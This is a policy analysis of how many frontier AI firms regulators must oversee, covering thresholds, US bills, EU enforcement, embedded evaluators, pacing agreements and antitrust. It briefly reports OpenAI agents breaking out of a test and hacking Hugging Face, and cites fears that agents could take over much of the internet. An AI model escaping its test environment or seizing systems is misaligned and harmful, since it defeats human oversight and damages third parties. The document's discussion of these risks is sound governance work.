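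The rest of the argument concerns risks that don't come from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important training method, or fail to notice that an employee was sabotaging its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can quickly make a safe product dangerous. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. An entity-based law also doesn't have to define a "new model", because it could require a firm to report regularly on any new capabilities it has found.

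The regulator can find most of the necessary information in company accounts, which is an advantage. But large technology companies do not have to separate frontier AI from the rest of their research, and the sample definition depends partly on what a developer intends its models to do. The law doesn't need to define a model, but somebody still has to decide which salaries and data centres count.

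A dollar threshold also becomes outdated. One billion dollars was about a tenth of Anthropic's total expenses in 2025, but by late 2026 Anthropic was spending that much on compute alone about every ten days. Unlike a fixed FLOP threshold, a spending threshold does not automatically cover more firms as training gets cheaper, but it can cover more because of the investment boom. If the boom ended, the number of covered firms might fall even as dangerous capabilities got cheaper to reach.

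Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a developer could split its spending among several companies to stay under the limit. They answer that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that splitting would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. This is convincing for American firms, but perhaps less so for foreign developers whose accounts a regulator can't easily inspect.

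They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to firms well behind the frontier. They reply that governments would still need special rules for the leaders, because new kinds of risk will probably appear there first. They admit they have no very good answer for the models further back. They mention restricting the use or possession of powerful models, which could threaten personal liberty, but seem to prefer spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

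Bommasani and colleagues, writing shortly before Ball and Ramakrishnan, were sceptical of general thresholds based on a developer's size. Among measures of cost, they preferred compute, ideally combined with something else. A threshold based on staff numbers would work badly because it would include any large retailer with a small AI team and miss a highly capable team of a hundred people. A threshold of $1 billion in spending on AI research would exclude such retailers. It would also include Elm, which a revenue test misses for now, because a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $840 million at the prices used earlier and Elm must also pay for experiments. But Cedar could easily stay below the threshold.

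### The bills before Congress

American legislators have mostly combined compute and financial thresholds. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) first applies a compute threshold, then sets the extent of a firm's obligations by its revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including those of companies under common control.

| Tier | Training compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
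|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Above 10^26 FLOP | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | Above 10^26 FLOP | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Above 10^26 FLOP | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A large frontier developer would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. For a very large one, a licensed outside organisation would also judge whether the framework was good enough. The five American developers with the most chips probably all meet the financial tests for the top tier, and Microsoft and Amazon would join them if they have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. In a statement published by the office of Rep. Obernolte, one of the bill's original sponsors, his colleague Scott Franklin welcomed the link to research spending because it would spare start-ups.

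Elm has a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP and spends enormous sums, but it wouldn't be a large frontier developer because the definition also requires revenue, and Elm has none. Another federal draft from June 2026 would require revenue above $50 million before a firm counted as a frontier developer at all, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, whereas the state laws use revenue only for their upper tier. That draft would not cover Elm, although Elm has one of the four best models in the table. If the purpose is to spare small firms, a test that a firm could meet through either revenue or spending would do so without exempting Elm.

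The July bill's official in charge of AI security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to consider better algorithms and cheaper hardware, and review the thresholds at least every two years. At the central rate of algorithmic progress, 10^26 FLOP would achieve by the first review what had previously taken 9 × 10^26. If a run of 3 × 10^25 could then produce a dangerous model, the official could not regulate it without a new law. The power to raise the thresholds helps keep the list of regulated firms short, but the official could not use it to add a developer like Cedar.

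An earlier bill, from 2025, was even less flexible. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Secretary of Energy could suggest a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This would protect firms from sudden changes, but it would also leave an old threshold in place whenever Congress was too busy or divided to act.

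By December 2026, Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's original sponsors, had revised it, and two stronger proposals had appeared. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are deployed, even if only within the company.

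Both proposals attach their main duties to models, so the number of firms they affect depends on which models qualify and when the duties begin. A requirement for approval before release would not affect Elm while it used its model only internally, but SAFE's tests could apply as soon as Elm's own staff started using the model. SAFE would also let the government limit how fast a company's capabilities, or the inputs to its models, may grow. Any such limit would need an agreed measure, which OpenAI and Anthropic are arguing about.

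### A short list or a fixed level of danger

A frontier-connected or high entity-based threshold suits a regulator with a small staff because it covers few firms. But some dangers depend on what a model can do, regardless of how good the best model is. If a score of 150 means that a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, Fir's model in two years will be as useful to that amateur as a model that scores 150 today. By then, a frontier-connected rule will cover only three of the six firms able to train such a model.

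There are still reasonable arguments for concentrating on the leading firms. Their models reach each new capability first, so testing them gives governments early warning. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that defenders will probably need the most capable models to protect infrastructure against weaker ones. A danger may also mostly pass as defences improve, in which case a law with a fixed capability threshold would keep adding firms and eventually cover a great many harmless ones.

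How much this matters depends on how long other firms take to match the leader. On the assumptions behind the table, Birch matches Alder's present score of 170 after about three months, Cedar and Elm after eight months, Dogwood after two years and Fir after more than four. Cedar publishes its weights, so once it reaches that score, Fir and anyone else with the chips to run the model no longer have to train their own. The useful warning time is therefore eight months, rather than the four years that might be long enough to develop a vaccine or repair a lot of vulnerable software. The frontier-connected rule never covers Cedar, and the revenue rule still doesn't cover it after two years.

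A law could deal with this by setting two thresholds, with heavy duties for the few firms near the frontier and a lighter duty to test before release for any developer whose model might pass a fixed level of capability. Heim and Koessler's first filter would suit the lighter duty if the regulator could lower the compute figure as algorithms improved. The lighter duty would cover many more firms, and their number would keep growing, but most of them would only have to run some tests and report the results.

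## Overseeing a few firms, and overseeing many

A regulator that oversees ten AI developers can get to know each of them, test their models before release and bring their chief executives into one room. With fifty developers, it has to rely much more on standard reports, complaints and spot checks. Close oversight of a few firms probably gives a government more control over the most dangerous new models, but it makes the government dependent on those firms. Such oversight also does little about older capabilities that many people already have. Dealing with those requires better defences, and perhaps limits on access to chips.

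### What governments did in 2026

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August. It can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release and restrict its access to the market. The Commission can also fine a provider just for refusing to answer a request for information.

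Fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover. At Anthropic's rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, less than the company spends on compute in three weeks. Anthropic could easily survive a fine of that size, so the power to keep a model out of the EU is probably the stronger threat.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks it now expects providers to have their documents ready. The office has also set up a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models.

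American officials have had fewer formal powers and have improvised more. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

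Officials can work this way when only two or three firms matter. With fifty developers, many of them abroad, they would need written rules. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework. Anthropic and OpenAI at least know from experience what officials may ask for, which a newcomer would have to guess.

The White House accord of 29 September also depended on there being few firms. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories besides President Trump as the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI. They represent the five developers with the most chips and Nvidia, those developers' best-known chip supplier. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent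 external auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports.

Some of the companies were already doing parts of what they promised. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing the promises, though the accord leaves open the possibility of making them law later. For now, its main value may be that critics can hold the companies to a public promise.

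### Dependence and capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without bribery. If only a few firms understand a technology, officials have to learn about it from them and may adopt their view of what is reasonable. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to examine the models because they are so complex. Rugaber and colleagues report that he also planned to consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the accord.

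In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months earlier. A regulator that read only the company's official submissions might never have heard of those concerns, but a whistleblower or an outsider working in the building might have passed them on.

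In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators, for example from METR, the same kind of access as its own employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as the finished model. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes teams that have desks, badges and company laptops and are free to publish what they find. Anthropic committed to the idea in September, and its embedded evaluators had started work by November.

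Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. However, a 2009 review that David Beim led for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that supervisors were often too deferential to the banks they oversaw. The freedom to publish should help to prevent this at AI companies, but Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors.

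Constantin objects that much of Amodei's plan has been binding on providers of systemic-risk models in the EU since August 2025. The criticism is fair, since Amodei's essay doesn't mention Europe. But the EU duties Constantin lists don't include the most ambitious parts of the plan, which are embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of progress.

A few powerful firms can also make decisions that affect everyone. On 28 September OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The decision was cautious, but OpenAI made it alone and could have chosen to continue the rollout. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the race to slow down. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*,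 also wants to ensure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest.

### Rules that keep rivals out

Firms can benefit from strict regulation if it hurts their competitors more. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, of seeking this advantage, calling his "doomsday fears" convenient for crushing the competition. In June he had compared possible future AI systems to nuclear material that could be made into weapons. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he called for the government to have the power to stop dangerous models.

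The charge is more convincing for some rules than for others. Suppose compliance takes 50 people at $500,000 each, or $25 million a year. This is less than a thousandth of what Anthropic spends on compute, so it would hardly deter anyone who could otherwise afford to compete at the frontier. But a training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $21 million, so the same duties could more than double the costs of a developer just above that threshold. If Anthropic wanted regulation to protect its position, it would gain most from heavy duties on developers that are still small. Lawfare reports that Amodei has repeatedly argued for sparing such companies.

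A testing requirement can also cause delays. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called Amodei's idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. He predicted that models would wait a long time for approval, which would handicap the United States against China (Fortune, 2026). A month's wait would have little effect on the ranking of American developers if all of them had to wait, but it would matter more in competition with Chinese developers only four to six months behind. The length of the wait would depend on the number of models and testers.

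### The case for slowing down together

Amodei wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety research can keep up. He gives two reasons for changing his mind in 2026. AI has become much better at helping to build the next generation of AI, which could make progress too fast to control. He also thinks a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over much of the internet in 6 to 12 months.

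Amodei rejects the objection that a pause would achieve nothing. He thinks the objection was correct in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. Today's models show many of the problems researchers need to study. He believes that an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) adds principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

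A company that slows down alone risks losing customers, since they pay a great deal for the last few months of progress. An agreement would remove much of that risk, and agreements are easier to keep in a small group. A textbook model of cartels shows why. Suppose that N firms share a yearly profit of π equally. A firm that breaks the agreement takes the whole profit until the others notice, after which competition leaves nobody with any. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit one period from now, where a period is the time it takes to notice a breach. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if

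(π/N) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ π, so N ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

If firms value next year's profit at 80 per cent of this year's and a breach takes a year to detect, the agreement can hold among at most five firms. If embedded evaluators cut detection time to three months, δ rises to about 0.95 and the limit to 18 firms. Real developers may be harder to keep in an agreement, because a firm that expects AI to improve itself could hope that a few months of cheating would give it a permanent lead. The model still suggests that three frontier developers could sustain an agreement themselves, but that fifty would need a government to enforce it.

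### The antitrust objection

The cartel model is also a good reason for suspicion, because economists developed it to explain how firms keep prices high. Amodei accepts that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult and needs government support. Constantin reports that Amodei asked Washington to mediate talks between competitors or to permit them within narrow limits.

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts judge most joint projects under the rule of reason, weighing the good effects on competition against the bad. They usually condemn a bare agreement to fix prices or limit output without weighing its effects. Developers can probably share safety test results with fairly low legal risk. An agreement to hold back better models looks much more like a limit on output.

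A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In the 1978 *National Society of Professional Engineers* case, engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument.

Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, and a lawsuit followed within ten days. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that the four companies coordinated a slowdown, which could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, because chief executives can publicly support the same idea without making one.

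Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and exemptions from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later dismissed the companies' request for exemptions as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

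Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of their coordination on AI safety. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, describes several existing routes with different degrees of legal protection and government oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a group of unnamed antitrust experts. Most of them opposed an exemption but thought that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan.

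The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't say how many people responded, so its survey can't establish what antitrust lawyers in general think. Its respondents still made useful arguments. One recalled that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting antitrust agencies weigh competition against safety, because the agencies know little about safety and might later have to consider many other social goals.

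A law that set the pace would avoid most of this problem, because companies could obey it without making an agreement with one another. One of the Chamber's respondents preferred regulation in advance to any exemption. A law would also leave the decision about speed with elected officials, which answers part of Karpf's objection. An agreement between companies could start sooner, but it would have to get past the courts and a hostile administration.

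### Whether a slowdown would entrench the leaders

Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that critics fear a slowdown would consolidate the leading companies' power just when many others were trying to catch up. The economics of entry only partly supports this fear.

In the earlier example, a $100 billion market has room for five developers, each of which spends $4 billion a year and just covers its costs. If they agree to spend only $2 billion each, every firm makes a profit of $2 billion, which is what worries antitrust lawyers. But the market then has room for √(100/2), or about seven firms, and once two more enter, almost all of the profit is gone. The original five keep their profit only if something other than the agreement keeps newcomers out.

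That could be the slowdown itself, if it applies to everyone. The table shows how different limits would affect a developer that starts 7 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's capability index, or about six months of progress at the recent pace.

| Who slows down | Frontier's yearly gain | Follower's yearly gain | Gap after one year | Time to cover that gap at the frontier's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
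| Nobody | 14 points | 14 points | 7 points | 6 months |
| Only the leaders | 7 points | 14 points | None | None |
| Everybody | 7 points | 7 points | 7 points | 12 months |

If only the leaders slow down, the follower catches up in a year. The follower might slow down too if its progress depends partly on copying the leaders, but it would still gain on them unless it slowed just as much. If every developer has to improve at half its previous pace, the gap in points stays the same, but the follower needs twice as long to close it. Limiting every developer's pace would therefore protect the leaders, while capping how capable any model may be would let others catch up.

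A legislator who wanted to slow frontier development without protecting the leading firms could apply the speed limit only to developers within, say, three months of the best model. The limit would cover more firms as they caught up. The law would need a good measure of capability, and companies just below the cutoff would have a reason to understate their models' capability.

Critics also warn that slowing down would let China take the lead. This conflicts with the fear that a slowdown would entrench the leaders, unless the limit held back American followers but not Chinese ones. Amodei wants to prevent that by seeking agreement with China while keeping export controls on chips. In September the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he saw little reason to cooperate further while the United States was ahead. Unless he changes his position, a long American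 slowdown would probably hurt the American leaders more by shrinking their lead than it would help them by holding back rivals.

### When many actors have the capability

Overseeing the leaders is less useful once hundreds of others can reproduce or download a capability. Heim and Pilz call the time before then the "critical period", and advise governments to use it to find out what the new capability can do and prepare for its spread. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson expect cheap "meek" models to approach the best ones, and conclude that governments need to rethink AI policy. If they are right, preparing for wide availability matters even more, because a leader's head start will eventually give it little advantage.

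Heim and Pilz want the leading developers to warn governments about dangerous capabilities, under agreed information-sharing arrangements. The developers can also use their better models to build defences, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Because they have much more computing power, they can run many more copies of a defensive model than an attacker can run of an offensive one.

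The critical period is short, since open-weight models are typically only four to ten months behind. Thirty days of government access before release would add only a month. But OpenAI and Anthropic often take months to release a finished model, so an embedded evaluator who saw it at the end of training could give much earlier warning. This is a separate argument for Amodei's evaluators that doesn't depend on slowing anybody down.

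Oversight of the largest developers can also miss specialised models that need little training compute. Heim and Pilz give the example of a model that predicts how viral proteins interact with a host and might help someone develop a weapon.

### Making society harder to damage

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means reducing the harm that an attack or accident can do, whoever is responsible. For instance, software companies could patch flaws faster, and makers of synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures work equally well against ten actors and ten thousand, and they don't require anyone to count models or estimate their training compute.

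The three researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will determine how fast it affects society. This gives governments some time. It is also the main weakness of relying on resilience, because defenders usually have to change organisations too. A hospital that wants to replace vulnerable software needs money, approval and trained staff, while an attacker may need only a downloaded model and a few evenings.

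Some attacks are also much easier to carry out than to stop. Heim and Pilz fear this may be true in biotechnology even if defenders have better models. Resilience is still worthwhile in these cases, but it can't be the only protection.

### Control at chips and cloud services

For capabilities that are hard to defend against, Heim and Pilz want governments to prepare tighter controls on access to compute. A government could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough chips for a large training run, and to refuse those it considers irresponsible. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the government would deal with far fewer firms than if it tried to find every possible developer.

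Better algorithms weaken this control every year. At 40 per cent of peak speed, about 3,200 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in three months. If the compute needed for the same capability falls threefold a year, about 120 H100s will be enough after three years, a tiny order among the millions of AI chips in the world. The control fails sooner for an open-weight model, because ten H100s can run GLM-5.3. To stop people from misusing it, a cloud company would have to watch what ordinary business customers do with a few rented machines.

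Letting cloud providers control access to chips would also give more power to already powerful companies. If Google and Amazon, which both back Anthropic, decided who may rent chips, they would be deciding which of Anthropic's rivals could train a model, so a public authority should make the rules and hear appeals. With those safeguards, compute controls could delay the spread of a very dangerous capability by months or perhaps a few years. The delay would help much only if governments used it to build defences.

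### How many staff a regulator needs

A regulator also needs more staff when it oversees more firms. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, which would be 3.6 for each of ten providers or 0.7 for each of fifty.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many are necessary, but a rough calculation is possible. Assume that the regulator needs 15 people for legal work, security and the development of tests, however many providers there are. Each provider has four supervisors who read its reports, follow up incidents and talk to its staff. It releases two new models a year, and six people spend eight weeks testing each one. This comes to 96 weeks of work, or about 2.2 full-time staff if each person works 44 weeks a year. The total is therefore

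staff = 15 + 6.2 × providers

A regulator could supervise providers well behind the frontier more lightly. If each provider takes half of one supervisor's time and releases one model a year, which two people check for two weeks, it needs about 0.6 staff. The table also includes a version with five evaluators working inside each fully supervised company.

| Regime | Staff for 10 providers | Staff for 50 providers | Staff per provider (10 → 50) |
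|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervision of all | 77 | 325 | 7.7 → 6.5 |
| Full supervision of all, with embedded evaluators | 127 | 575 | 12.7 → 11.5 |
| Full supervision of ten, light supervision of the rest | 77 | 101 | 7.7 → 2.0 |

On these assumptions, the EU's 36 people could do the shared work and fully supervise about three providers, but they would be badly overstretched with ten. The result depends most on how long testing takes. If it took 24 weeks per model instead of 8, full supervision would need about 120 people for ten providers and 540 for fifty. Automated tests could reduce the number of people needed.

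The calculation also shows when Sacks's queue would form. If all 36 people worked only on testing, in six teams, they could test 33 models a year. Ten providers would send them 20 models, so waits would be short. Fifty providers would send them 100, leaving 67 untested at the end of the first year. A government that required approval before release would have to hire many more testers first, or require full tests only for models near the frontier.

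A regulator would probably find it harder to recruit staff than to fund them. Full supervision of fifty providers would take 325 people who can test frontier models. At $250,000 per person, that would cost about $81 million a year, less than Anthropic spends on compute in a day. However, the companies they would supervise can pay them far more. The regulator could borrow staff from independent evaluators such as METR, but if Amodei's plan succeeds, every frontier company will want the same people for its own embedded teams.
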